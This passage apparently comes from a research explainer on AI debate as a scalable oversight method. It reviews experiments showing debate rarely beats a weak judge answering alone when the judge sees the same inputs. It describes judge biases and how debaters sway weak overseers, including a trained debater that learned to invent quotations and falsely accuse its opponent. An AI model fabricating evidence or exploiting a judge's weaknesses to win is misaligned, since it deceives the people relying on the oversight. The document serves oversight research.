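# Why debate adds little when the judge sees everything the debaters see

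## Debate, its baselines and what the judge is allowed to see

In AI debate, two models argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge decides which answer is right. The judge may be a person or a weaker model. Debate is a method of scalable oversight, the area of AI safety research on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

Debate is meant to address a limit of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train language models. In RLHF, people rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards outputs they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), the original proposal, ranks tasks by how hard it is for people to make that judgement. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves. They cannot perform others, such as making a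 robot do a backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. In the hardest tasks, answers may have flaws too subtle for people to notice. A second model could point out those flaws, but its objections may have flaws of their own, and so on. Debate turns this series of objections into a game between the two models.

Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge only has to settle the last point in dispute, rather than compare every destination in the world. Debate therefore relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and they say that only experiments can show where this claim holds.

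"AI safety via debate" also makes a theoretical argument by analogy with computational complexity. It models the human judge as an algorithm H whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the question q. Alone, H can answer the questions in the class P. If a model supplies an argument x and H checks it, H can answer the questions in NP, which are those for which some x makes H(q, x) true. If a second model searches for a rebuttal y, H should accept only if some x survives every possible y. When the number of turns can also grow polynomially, perfect play lets H answer any question in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and that most computer scientists believe is much larger.

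The judge in this argument has the whole question from the start, so debate helps only through the debaters' greater power to search and calculate. The theory therefore gives some reason to expect debate to help even when the judge and debaters see the same material. In the small experiment that accompanied the theory, however, the judge saw only a few pixels of an image. The theory also assumes perfect debaters and a judge who never errs on the final step, and no real experiment has had either.

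### One debate, step by step

Most later experiments follow, with small changes, the procedure that Khan, Hughes and colleagues used in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The experimenter takes a multiple-choice question with a known answer and keeps only the right option and one wrong one. Khan and colleagues kept the wrong option that human annotators had marked as the most tempting. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues picked the wrong option at random, which presumably makes the questions easier.

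Two copies of the same model then take one option each. Their instructions are nearly identical and contain the rules, the answer to defend and the transcript so far. In every round, each debater reasons in a private scratchpad that neither the opponent nor the judge can read, then writes its public argument. If the turns are simultaneous, both debaters see only the earlier rounds. If the turns alternate, the second speaker also sees what the first has just written. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses simultaneous turns because earlier work had found that judges favoured whoever spoke second, though Kenton and colleagues compared the two styles and found no significant difference.

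Debates usually run for three rounds. Khan and colleagues chose three so that a debater could state its case in the first round, attack the opponent's in the second and defend its own in the third. They had no evidence that three rounds made judges more accurate. Their best results with AI judges came after one or two rounds, and weaker judges such as GPT-3.5-Turbo got worse after the second. They capped each argument at 150 words because AI judges tend to favour the longer argument. They also had the judge read every transcript twice, with the order of the debaters swapped, because AI judges favour a debater based on where its argument appears on the page. After the last round, the judge reads the transcript and chooses an answer, which the experimenter checks against the known one.

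Debate experiments assign models opposing sides, even though a model may have to defend an answer it may think is wrong, because a judge could otherwise score well just by trusting the model. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when free to choose a side, argued for the correct answer to grade-school maths problems more than 90% of the time. A judge who believed everything it said would therefore score above 90% without supervising anything. Assigning sides prevents this, but because companies train these models to be honest, a model that has to argue for a falsehood sometimes concedes. Khan and colleagues saw this often on exam-style questions. A concession gives the judge the right answer and makes debate look better than it is.

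### Consultancy and direct answering

A judge's accuracy after a debate means little without a baseline. Most studies compare debate with consultancy, a baseline that Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced and named in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer, and the judge may question it before accepting or rejecting its case. The model defends the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, in which one persuasive system faces a rater who cannot check it.

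Debate usually beats consultancy, but this doesn't prove much, because consultancy can make a judge less accurate than having no help. Suppose a judge who is right 80% of the time alone accepts 90% of a consultant's correct cases but rejects only 50% of the incorrect ones. If the consultant argues for the correct answer half the time, the judge's accuracy falls to 70%. A debate that only brought the judge back to 80% would beat consultancy by ten points without improving on the judge's unaided accuracy. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues similarly object that the comparison shows that hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. In their small test, with GPT-4o mini as judge, consultancy did worse than no help on a score of how far a method rewards true arguments over false ones.

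The same pattern appears in real data. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked people to judge factual claims about COVID-19 before and after hearing from AI systems with access to reference sources. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate therefore finished about ten points ahead of consultancy, but only 6.9 of those points are improvement on the judges' own first answers. The rest comes from the drop in accuracy under consultancy and that group's slightly lower starting accuracy.

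One repair is to let the consultant choose its side, which is called open consultancy. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, prefer it because, they argue, forcing a consultant to argue for a false answer artificially weakens the baseline. The more basic comparison is direct answering, in which the judge gets the question and the two options and answers without help from another model. Khan and colleagues call this the naive judge, and Kenton and colleagues "QA without article".

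Direct answering is a poor baseline when the debaters have a document that the judge hasn't read, because almost any protocol that gives the judge some of the document will look good by comparison. When the judge has the same material as the debaters, the comparison is fair, because the debate adds only what the debaters wrote. If the judge does as well without it, the debate was not worth running. Kenton and colleagues therefore call improving on direct answering a key challenge for debate. In their experiments, debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but on closed questions, which have answer options and no source text, it did little or no better than direct answering.

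### Measuring the gain

The debate advantage is the judge's accuracy after a debate minus the same judge's accuracy when answering directly, in percentage points. A judge who scores 80% when answering directly and 82% after a debate has a debate advantage of 2 points.

Whether 2 points is a lot depends on how much there was to gain. If the debaters themselves would score 90% on these questions, the gap between judge and debater is 10 points, and debate has closed a fifth of it:

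(82 − 80) / (90 − 80) = 0.2

Researchers call this ratio the "performance gap recovered". For a judge, the bottom of the scale is its unaided accuracy, but the top varies. Khan and colleagues used the same judge's accuracy with the full text as the top, and found that debate recovered about 60% of the gap on passages hidden from the judge. When the judge already has the text, researchers have to use the stronger model's accuracy instead. Training experiments change both ends of the scale. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on maths problems with a weaker model as judge. The trained model's own accuracy, not the judge's, peaked at 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% when an automatic answer checker supplied the reward. Debate therefore recovered 45% of the gap, but this was a gain of only about 2 points.

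Small advantages are also hard to detect. Kenton and colleagues sampled 128 questions per task in their 2024 comparison. At 80% accuracy, that gives a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a 2-point advantage on one task could easily be luck. Pooling several tasks helps, but it averages over questions on which debate may have quite different effects.

Experimenters obtain the baseline in two ways. One is to have the judge answer in a separate run without a debate. This is easy with AI judges, and the earlier run can't affect the later one because a model keeps no memory of it. People do remember, so Khan and colleagues gave their human judges new questions in every experiment, including the one that measured direct answering. Differences in difficulty between the sets of questions could therefore have affected the comparison.

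The other way is to ask the same judge before and after the debate, as Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues did. Each judge then serves as its own control, and the experimenter can see which answers changed. A judge might start with 80 of 100 answers right. If debate corrects 6 of the 20 wrong answers and overturns 4 of the 80 right ones, the net gain is again 2 points, but the fix rate is 30% and the break rate is 5%. These two rates are far more informative about the debate's effect than the net gain. The weakness is that the first answer may influence the second. A judge may stick to it, or may improve on it just by looking at the question again. Without a group that answers twice but reads no debate, the experimenter can't separate these effects from the debate's.

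A before-and-after baseline also depends on the judge's starting state. In some of their runs, Carro and colleagues planted a general belief about the topic in the AI judge's instructions, true in half the cases and false in the other half. GPT-4o then went from 53.8% before debate to 60.9% after it, a significant gain of seven points. With no planted belief, the same model went from 86.4% to 84.9%, which was not a significant change. The seven-point gain is evidence that debate can partly undo a false belief, but it is not a debate advantage in the sense above, because the judge still scored about 25 points lower than it did with no planted belief and no debate.

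### Hidden evidence, capability gaps and symmetry

Khan and colleagues distinguish three regimes for debate experiments and recommend a baseline for each.

| Regime | What separates judge and debaters | Recommended baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden evidence | The debaters have a source that the judge cannot see; the models may be equally able | Consultancy |
| Capability gap | The debaters are stronger models than the judge | The judge's own accuracy, with worked examples or step-by-step reasoning |
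| Symmetry | Nothing: one model plays every part, with the same information | That model's own accuracy, measured in the same way |

An experiment can give the judge both less information and less ability than the debaters. Kenton and colleagues did this when they gave an article to strong debaters and withheld it from a weaker judge. In the symmetric regime, by contrast, no one supervises a stronger system. That regime tests whether a model can improve its own answers by arguing with itself, so a failure there is only weak evidence against debate as a means of oversight.

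In the cases of interest here, the judge and debaters get the same question, options, text and images, but the debaters may still be able to work out answers that the judge can't. Elasky and colleagues used ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from example grids. Given the same grids, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the debater, solved 62.5% of the puzzles alone, while Gemini 3 Flash, the judge, solved 12.5%. The gaps were narrower on their programming problems, at about 9 to 13 percentage points, but still left ample room for debate to help.

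A capability gap can be in knowledge as well as reasoning. If a debater learned a chemistry fact in training that the judge never learned, that fact is part of the capability gap rather than hidden evidence, because no one withheld it from the judge. Such a fact can be harder for the judge to use than a hidden passage. Khan and colleagues let debaters quote the source text and used a program to confirm that each quotation was genuine, but they note that a strong model's background knowledge may be difficult to cite or verify. The debaters' private reasoning is also part of the capability gap. The judge cannot read it, but a sufficiently able judge could reproduce it because it starts from material the judge also has.

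In most experiments where the debaters are much more capable than the judge but all see the same inputs, the judge is right about as often after the debate as when answering alone. This happens even though the debaters can often work out answers that the judge gets wrong, and have several rounds to explain them. Either their arguments add little to what the judge could already find in the question, or they add more but the judge cannot tell the sound argument from the unsound one.

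## Experiments on text questions with AI judges

Khan and colleagues first tried debate on ordinary exam questions that every model could read in full. The trials failed, and the team describes them in an appendix as part of its case for hiding passages from the judge. Most of the evidence on text questions comes from a much larger comparison that Kenton and colleagues ran later.

### Early trials with GPT-4 and Claude 2

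In Khan and colleagues' first trial, two copies of GPT-4 argued for different answers and a third copy judged. The questions came from ten public benchmarks, including MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. Khan and colleagues compared debate with the best score GPT-4 reached alone using any of four methods: answering at once, answering after five worked examples, reasoning step by step, and making a plan before carrying it out. Debate did worse on nine of the ten benchmarks and better only on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

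The comparison slightly favours the baseline, since the highest of four noisy scores is often high partly by luck, but debate used many more model calls per question. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work on reasoning tasks in which argument between copies of a model did no better than a majority vote over the same number of answers.

Because one model played every role, this trial tested self-improvement rather than oversight. Khan and colleagues therefore also had Claude 2 judge debates between copies of GPT-4, a stronger model. On tasks such as MMLU, Claude 2 did no better with the debates than when it answered the questions on its own. Khan and colleagues gave no accuracy figures for the Claude 2 trial, but suspected that Claude 2 was too poor at weighing arguments to benefit from them.

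Khan and colleagues thought debate may have added little when GPT-4 judged itself because GPT-4 already scored above 70% on all ten benchmarks without help. To test this, they turned to GPQA, a set of very hard questions that biologists, physicists and chemists wrote so that a web search would not easily answer them. GPT-4 got fewer than 40% of these right, even with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, and debate didn't help there either. After reading the transcripts, Khan and colleagues had the impression that the debaters didn't know enough to make a persuasive case. Dan Valentine, who shared first authorship of the paper, later said that debate mostly makes results worse where the model does well alone, and that the debaters can't produce valid arguments where it does badly. This applies only when judge and debaters are equally capable, since a stronger debater might know things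 the judge doesn't.

Khan and colleagues also found that on MMLU, the debater assigned the wrong answer often couldn't make a plausible case for it, so it conceded or pointed out the errors in its own argument. Rewriting the instructions didn't fix this, and one small change to the consultant's prompt led it to concede on a further 3% of questions. They attributed the concessions to RLHF, which rewards honesty, and expected that models trained only to be helpful would debate better. Concessions were rarer with hidden stories, because a long story usually contains some quotations that seem to support the wrong answer.

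Concessions make exam questions a poor test of debate, but they can't explain all of the disappointing results, because they usually raise the judge's accuracy. They lower it only when the debater model is mistaken and gives up the right answer. If GPT-4 debaters always conceded when assigned an answer GPT-4 wouldn't choose, the debate would give the judge only GPT-4's own answer. A GPT-4 judge would then do no better than it does by answering directly, but a Claude 2 judge should rise to GPT-4's level. Claude 2 didn't, so either concessions were too rare to matter in that trial or Claude 2 failed to use them.

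Valentine didn't regard the negative results as strong evidence. The team had spent only a few weeks on shared-input debates, had trained no models, and thought that better prompting might still make debate work.

### Nine tasks and four judges

To test debate on several kinds of capability gap, Kenton and colleagues sampled 128 questions from each of nine tasks. They reduced every question to two answer options, so a judge who guesses scores 50%. The experiments took about five million model calls.

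Three of the tasks hide text from the judge. They are QuALITY, which uses the long stories from Khan and colleagues' main experiments; BoolQ, which consists of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles; and a version of GPQA in which only the debaters see an expert's explanation of the answer. A fourth task combines text with images that judge and debaters both see. The remaining five are closed questions:

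| Task | What the question asks | The two options |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | School and college exam questions in many subjects | The right answer and a random wrong one |
| GPQA | Very hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics | The right answer and a random wrong one |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite a common falsehood | The right answer and a random wrong one |
| GSM8KQA | Grade-school arithmetic word problems | Two computer programs, only one of which produces the right number |
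| PrOntoQA | Logic puzzles with invented premises | A valid chain of reasoning and a copy with "is" and "is not" swapped |

Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters. In each of three rounds, it wrote four drafts of each argument and picked the one it rated most persuasive. The judges were Gemma 7B (a small open model), GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Each judge read the transcript and answered without writing out any reasoning. It also answered the same questions directly.

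Kenton and colleagues tested debate and direct answering on the same questions, so they could compare the two with a paired permutation test. A program swaps the two methods' labels on a random selection of questions and recalculates the difference in accuracy, repeating this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of these reshuffled differences that are at least as large as the real one. Kenton and colleagues treated p-values below 0.05 as significant. They ran the test on each group of tasks as a whole, so each judge's closed-question result combines 640 questions.

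### The closed questions, judge by judge

The effect of debate varied across the four judges. Gemma 7B did worse with debate than when answering directly, while GPT-3.5 did better (p = 0.037). Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference (p = 0.1). Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging debates between copies of itself, did worse, as GPT-4 had in Khan and colleagues' trials.

Kenton and colleagues give most weight to the results with GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges. They think Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from the arguments. The idea that a judge needs some minimum ability before debate can help goes back to a 2019 paper by Irving and Askell, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety research. Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters, so it had nothing to learn from them. On this reading, the experiment shows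 a small benefit or none.

That seems fair, though dropping two of the four judges after seeing the results makes the evidence look tidier than it is. If Kenton and colleagues had applied a Bonferroni correction for testing four judges, the significance threshold would have fallen from 0.05 to 0.0125, and GPT-3.5's gain, the only positive result, would have missed it. The results also don't show that GPT-3.5 benefited and Gemini 1.0 Pro did not. The two were about equally good judges, and their p-values of 0.037 and 0.1 are compatible with the same modest gain in both.

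Debate could have raised accuracy more than it did on the closed questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 84% of them correctly on its own, and the weaker judges were generally less accurate, so they would have improved noticeably if they had been able to extract what the debaters knew. With the same models and much the same instructions, debate clearly helped when the debaters had an article that the judge lacked, beating direct answering for every judge except Gemma 7B. Its benefit was doubtful on the closed questions, where no evidence was hidden from the judge.

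Kenton and colleagues also tried open consultancy, in which Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. On closed questions, the weaker judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with debate. They could do well by agreeing with the consultant, which was right 84% of the time, but when it was wrong, they usually accepted its answer. Debate made them less likely to accept Gemini's correct answers but much better at rejecting its mistakes.

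Catching the strong model's mistakes may matter more for oversight than average accuracy, so a method that helps judges catch them might be worth using even if it never raises their overall score. But Kenton and colleagues compared how well judges catch these mistakes only between debate and consultancy. A weak judge answering alone never sees the strong model's case for a wrong answer, so it may avoid many of the same mistakes without debate.

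*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* summarizes these results by saying that, without hidden evidence, debate does not significantly outperform asking the weak judge directly. This omits the GPT-3.5 result but describes the overall pattern accurately.

### Whether the finding holds for knowledge questions

The closed group mixes two kinds of task. MMLU, GPQA and TruthfulQA depend heavily on what a model knows. The arithmetic and logic tasks, which make up 256 of the 640 questions, include everything needed to find the answer. The judge in these tasks compares two worked solutions, and a debater can point to the exact line where one goes wrong. A debater can't do anything similar with a fact about enzymes that the judge has never learned. Debate could therefore help on arithmetic and logic but not on knowledge questions, or the reverse, and the pooled figure wouldn't show the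 difference.

Kenton and colleagues plotted results for each task but ran their significance tests on pooled groups of tasks. The samples for single tasks were too small to detect modest differences. Suppose debate changed whether the judge was right on 30% of questions, with gains and losses nearly balanced. On a single task of 128 questions, debate's advantage would need to be about 9 or 10 percentage points to be significant. On the three knowledge tasks together, it would still need to be between 5 and 6 points.

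The pooled result can't show that debate has no effect on knowledge questions, but other evidence makes a large benefit unlikely. Khan and colleagues saw no improvement when Claude 2 judged MMLU debates. In a late 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who helped introduce the consultancy baseline, described Kenton and colleagues' results on tasks such as GPQA and MMLU as not positive and a little disappointing.

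TruthfulQA is the most likely exception among the knowledge tasks, since GPT-4 did better on it after debating itself. This may be because a model has often learned both the popular misconception and the correction, and a debate may bring up the correction when a direct question would have prompted the misconception. If so, debate could help even when the debaters have no information that the judge lacks.

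### More rounds, better arguments and worked examples

A poor design could also have made debate less effective, so Kenton and colleagues tried several changes to the procedure, one at a time, and looked at the effect on each group of tasks.

Cutting the debate from three rounds to one made no significant difference. In the theory behind debate, the exchange of objections is a large part of what helps the judge, but if judges do as well after the opening statements, rebuttals are adding little. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also found that the number of turns had no effect. They suggest that their grade-school maths problems may have been too simple, since under the original theory longer debates should help only on harder problems.

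The number of rounds can matter when the judge is weak and the models have been trained to debate. In their 2026 training experiments on maths problems, Kenton and colleagues compared three formats. In the first, one model, Alice, gave a solution. In the second, another model, Bob, then criticised it, and in the third, Alice also replied to Bob. When they repeated the comparison with a weakened judge, training with Alice's reply produced nearly the same accuracy as training with the standard judge and no reply. Bob had learned to invent quotations and to accuse Alice of misreading the problem, so it makes sense that an easily swayed judge needed to hear her reply. The debaters in the 2024 experiments had no training in debate, and the authors suggested then that training might make later rounds more useful.

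The quality of the arguments also mattered little. Kenton and colleagues replaced the best of four drafts with a single draft and saw no substantial fall in accuracy. They call this a mildly negative sign for training. Picking the most persuasive draft is a low-compute way to approximate training, since both push the debater towards arguments that win. Picking the best draft did seem to make debaters more persuasive, but it did not make judges significantly more accurate. The selection method may be partly responsible. Khan and colleagues had scored each draft by how strongly a model in the judge's position favoured it, whereas Kenton and colleagues asked the debater model to pick the most persuasive draft.

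Giving the judge six worked examples of judging didn't reliably help, and neither did asking it to reason before answering. Showing each question with the options in both orders made no significant difference to average accuracy, but it showed that judges often favoured an answer because of its position, and did so more in debates than under the other methods. This bias could be one way a transcript makes a capable judge worse, although Kenton and colleagues did not measure how many errors it caused.

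These tests rule out a few easy fixes, but they have the same limited statistical power as the main comparison, so each change could still add a point or two.

### Stronger debaters

If debate is to work as oversight, judges should become more accurate as debaters improve. Khan and colleagues found this pattern with hidden stories. Kenton and colleagues looked for it across all their tasks, using five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro, and Gemini 1.5 Pro with either one draft or the best of four. The debaters met in one-round debates, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as judge, and Kenton and colleagues turned their wins and losses into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. With ratings E₁ and E₂, the first debater's expected share of wins is:

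1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/500))

A debater with a 100-point lead should therefore win about 61% of the time.

On the hidden-passage tasks, stronger models had higher ratings and their debates led to more accurate judgements. On closed questions, the five debaters' ratings were closer together, and judge accuracy varied less from one debater to another. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judges depend more on the debaters when the debaters control access to the text. On a closed question, a judge can form its own view whatever the debaters say.

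The choice of judge makes the closed-question result less surprising. The strongest debaters in the tournament were only as capable as the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the weakest were well below its level. A second run with Gemini 1.0 Pro as judge is more relevant because some debaters were stronger than the judge. Its results were broadly similar, apart from better ratings for Gemma 7B, but the most capable debater was still only one model generation ahead of the judge.

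Debaters also won more often when arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one, especially on closed questions. On those questions, truthful debaters can win more often even if their arguments have no effect, because a judge who ignored the transcript and got 84% of the answers right from its own knowledge would also give 84% of the wins to the truthful side. Better evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie would be an advantage for the truthful side that grows as the debaters get stronger. Khan and colleagues saw this in debates about stories hidden from the judge, but Kenton and colleagues found no clear trend on closed questions.

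### Training the judge

Kenton and colleagues offered another reason for the weak results. Developers train and test language models mainly on answering questions, and rarely on judging debates, so the judge is better prepared to answer a question directly than to judge a debate about it. They proposed a modest amount of extra training in judging.

Charlie George, of the AI research company Elicit, tried this in *GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* (2024). The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, again cut down to two options. Again, a judge that was only prompted, here GPT-3.5, did no better after reading debates between stronger models than when it answered directly, whichever model was debating.

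George then fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 to answer 500 questions directly and another to judge debates between copies of GPT-4o about the same questions. On new questions, the version that judged debates was more accurate. The direct-answer version is a good baseline because both versions had the same amount of training on the same questions. The advantage disappeared when George used GPT-4o as the judge, as one would expect if the debates gave GPT-3.5 information that GPT-4o already had.

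It is less clear what the judge learned. GPT-4o may argue less convincingly when it has to defend an answer it would otherwise label false. After 500 examples, a judge could use hedging or vagueness to infer which answer the stronger model would give, without understanding the chemistry or law under discussion. This would improve accuracy as long as the debaters' arguments showed these signs, but a debater trained to win would learn to avoid them. Researchers could test this by using debaters that argue equally well for both sides, or by removing the substance of the arguments, and measuring how much of the gain remains.

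Training a judge also requires questions with known answers. In real oversight, those will come from problems people can already check, so the judge's skill would have to carry over to problems they can't. George describes the results as early and lists testing a wider range of models and datasets, using human judges, and training judges and debaters together as next steps. In his talk, Michael calls the results "very preliminary" and asks for more evidence.

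### Trials from 2025 and 2026

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues report the later result most favourable to debate. They used 100 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, with GPT-4o mini as judge and versions of Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 as debaters. Debate outscored every alternative they tested, including the judge working alone. Their score for a debate with simultaneous turns is equivalent to a measure of the judge's accuracy, so the comparison with the unaided judge is meaningful.

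The test is small, though, and some of the Claude debaters had a calculator that the judge lacked. This gave them an advantage beyond their own ability, although the judge could in principle do the same arithmetic by hand. Concessions may also have helped, since a wrong sum is hard to defend. Most importantly, these are arithmetic problems, so the result gives some reason to think that debate can help a judge follow a calculation, but it has no bearing on questions that depend on a missing fact.

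The most relevant recent work on harder questions is *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). It used three expert-level benchmarks, GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, with judges weaker than the models advising them. This is close to the experiment Khan and colleagues had recommended, which was to return to GPQA with a capability gap once better models were available.

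In Jiang and colleagues' variation on the usual setup, two models, called consultants, first answer each question independently. The experiment keeps only questions on which they disagree and one of them is right. In debate, each consultant must defend its first answer to the end. In disagreement resolution, the two look for the specific point that divides them, and either may switch to the other's answer. The judge then reads the exchange and decides. Average accuracy was 49.2% with debate and 62.1% with disagreement resolution.

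The debate figure is low, given that a judge who always picked one of the consultants' two answers at random would score 50%. Concessions and half-hearted arguments are unlikely to be the cause, because both consultants were defending answers they had reached themselves. The selection of questions may explain it. Two strong models disagree mostly on questions that are difficult for them, and a weaker judge is least able to tell who is right on those questions. Debate might do better on a full set of questions, though many of the added ones would be easier for the judge to answer alone.

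Nor does the higher figure necessarily mean that the judges understood more. Jiang and colleagues' own analysis assumes that a judge nearly always accepts an answer on which the consultants agree. Leaving aside small errors, its accuracy is then:

P(consultants agree on the right answer) + P(they still disagree) × P(judge picks the right one)

In debate, the first term is zero because the debaters may not change sides. Suppose disagreement resolution led the consultants to the right answer 45% of the time, led them to the wrong one 20% of the time, and left them divided 35% of the time. A judge who tossed a coin whenever they were divided would score 62.5%. An improvement like the one Jiang and colleagues report could therefore come entirely from strong models correcting each other. That would be useful when the models are honest, which Jiang and colleagues assume, but the judge would be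 supervising very little. We also can't tell from the gap between the two protocols whether either improves on direct answering.

Results with newer models have not overturned the finding either. In the study by Carro and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. The AI judges ranged from small open models, which had the largest capability gap with the debater, to proprietary models such as GPT-5.2, which had the smallest. Overall, the study found that debate led people, but not weaker AI models, to correct their judgements.

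The finding therefore still holds on knowledge questions for AI judges without special training, but it has less support than its frequent repetition might suggest. Its main evidence is a comparison between models from 2023 and 2024 that could have missed a gain of a few points. None of the later trials repeated that comparison directly, because they changed the type of question, the rules of debate or the training of the judge. Of these changes, only training the judge has produced a gain over direct answering on MMLU-type questions, and so far that result comes from a single set of experiments with GPT-3.5.

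## Experiments on questions with images

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues' 2024 comparison also included one task with images, which used questions from *MMMU* (2023), a benchmark of about 11,500 problems from college exams, quizzes and textbooks. MMMU questions combine text with charts, diagrams, maps, chemical structures and other pictures. The judge and the debaters all saw the image, and each question had two answer options.

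Debate and direct answering did not differ significantly (p = 0.11). Consultancy did worse. In their main text, Kenton and colleagues call it significantly worse than the other methods, but they note in an appendix that its gap with debate was not clearly significant on this task.

Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model in the study that could read images, so it had to play both debaters and the judge. The judge therefore had the same evidence and abilities as the debaters, and they were likely to misread the same details. The result can't show whether debate would help a judge with weaker vision than the debaters.

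The debaters' one advantage was that they could reason before arguing, while the judge had to answer at once. That can matter a lot on such questions. On a harder version of the benchmark, step-by-step reasoning raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 42.7% to 55.0% (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *MMMU-Pro*). There was also plenty of room for improvement, since Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the right option only 71% of the time when answering alone. But a single task of 128 questions could easily have missed a modest gain.

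### Questions that don't need the image

Many MMMU questions barely depend on the image. One shows a cartoon in which a figure represents the Grange, a nineteenth-century American farmers' organisation, and asks which group supported it most strongly. Llama 3 70B, a text-only model, picked "Western farmers" from general knowledge. Another asks for the labels on a diagram of a virus infecting a bacterium. The same model wrote that it couldn't see the image, then chose the option that listed the stages in their usual order.

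To remove questions that can be answered without the image, Yue and colleagues gave MMMU to four text-only models, ten times each, and dropped every question that at least three of them usually got right. One version of Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 62.2% on MMMU and 57.6% on the questions that remained. Newer models can do even more without the image. In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested five recent small models on the text alone. The models averaged 51.2%, about twice what guessing among four options would give. After removing questions that models could answer this way, along with faulty questions and those that nearly every model solves, the researchers kept only 15.7% of their MMMU questions.

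Cutting the options to two makes the image less necessary still. Suppose a model either knows the answer from the text or guesses. A score of 51.2% with four options then means that it knows about 35% of the answers, and with two options it would score about 67%:

0.35 + 0.65 / 4 ≈ 0.51

0.35 + 0.65 / 2 ≈ 0.67

This is not far below the 71% that Gemini 1.5 Pro scored with the images. Gemini 1.5 Pro is an older model and may have known fewer answers from the text, but a good share of the questions in the image task were probably closed questions too. Including them would also dilute any effect of debate on the rest. If debate added 10 points on the questions that needed the image and nothing on the other 35%, the overall gain would be 6.5 points, too small to detect reliably.

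### A judge who sees only a few pixels

The original debate experiment produced a much larger gain, but its judge saw only a few pixels of each image. Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits in white on black. Both debaters saw the whole digit. An honest debater claimed the true digit and a liar claimed a false one, then they took turns revealing one non-black pixel each until they had revealed four or six in total. They could choose which pixels to reveal but couldn't lie about them. The judge was a small neural network trained in advance to recognise digits from random pixels.

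| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar may switch digits | Debate, liar must commit to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The usual summary of this experiment compares the judge's accuracy on random pixels with its accuracy in debates where the liar must commit to a digit, a gain of 37 points with four pixels and 29.5 with six. The two tasks differ slightly, because the judge picks from ten digits with random pixels but compares only the two claimed digits when the liar must commit. If the liar may switch, the judge again picks from all ten, and any wrong pick counts as a win for the liar. On that stricter comparison, debate adds 11.5 points with four pixels and 15 with six.

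The gain has to come from the choice of pixels, because the judge is the same network with or without a debate, receives the same number of pixels, and gets no explanations. If the digit is a 9 and the liar claims it is a 4, the honest debater can reveal a pixel from the stroke that closes the top of the 9, whereas a random pixel would often fall on a stroke that the two digits share. The lies that worked support this explanation. They were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, for example that a 4 was a 9. The honest debater could have refuted these by revealing a black pixel where the false digit would have a stroke, but the rules allowed only non-black pixels.

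Irving and colleagues hid the image from the judge because few AI systems in 2018 were more capable than people. They used the debaters' extra information as a stand-in for greater ability. The MMMU test removed that information advantage without replacing it with a real difference in ability. When the judge can already see the whole image, a debater can't reveal more of it and can only point to parts of it and say what they mean.

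### Three ways to get an image wrong

How much pointing helps depends on why the judge was wrong. Suppose a biochemistry question shows a graph and asks for an enzyme's Km, the concentration of its raw material, or substrate, at which the enzyme works at half its top speed. The graph plots 1/v, where v is the enzyme's speed, against 1/S, where S is the concentration. The points fall on a straight line:

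1/v = (Km / Vmax) × (1/S) + 1/Vmax

Here Vmax is the top speed. Setting 1/v to zero shows that the line crosses the horizontal axis at −1/Km, to the left of the origin. In this graph it crosses at −0.5, so Km is 2. The judge gets this wrong, and a debater tells the judge to look at the lower left axis.

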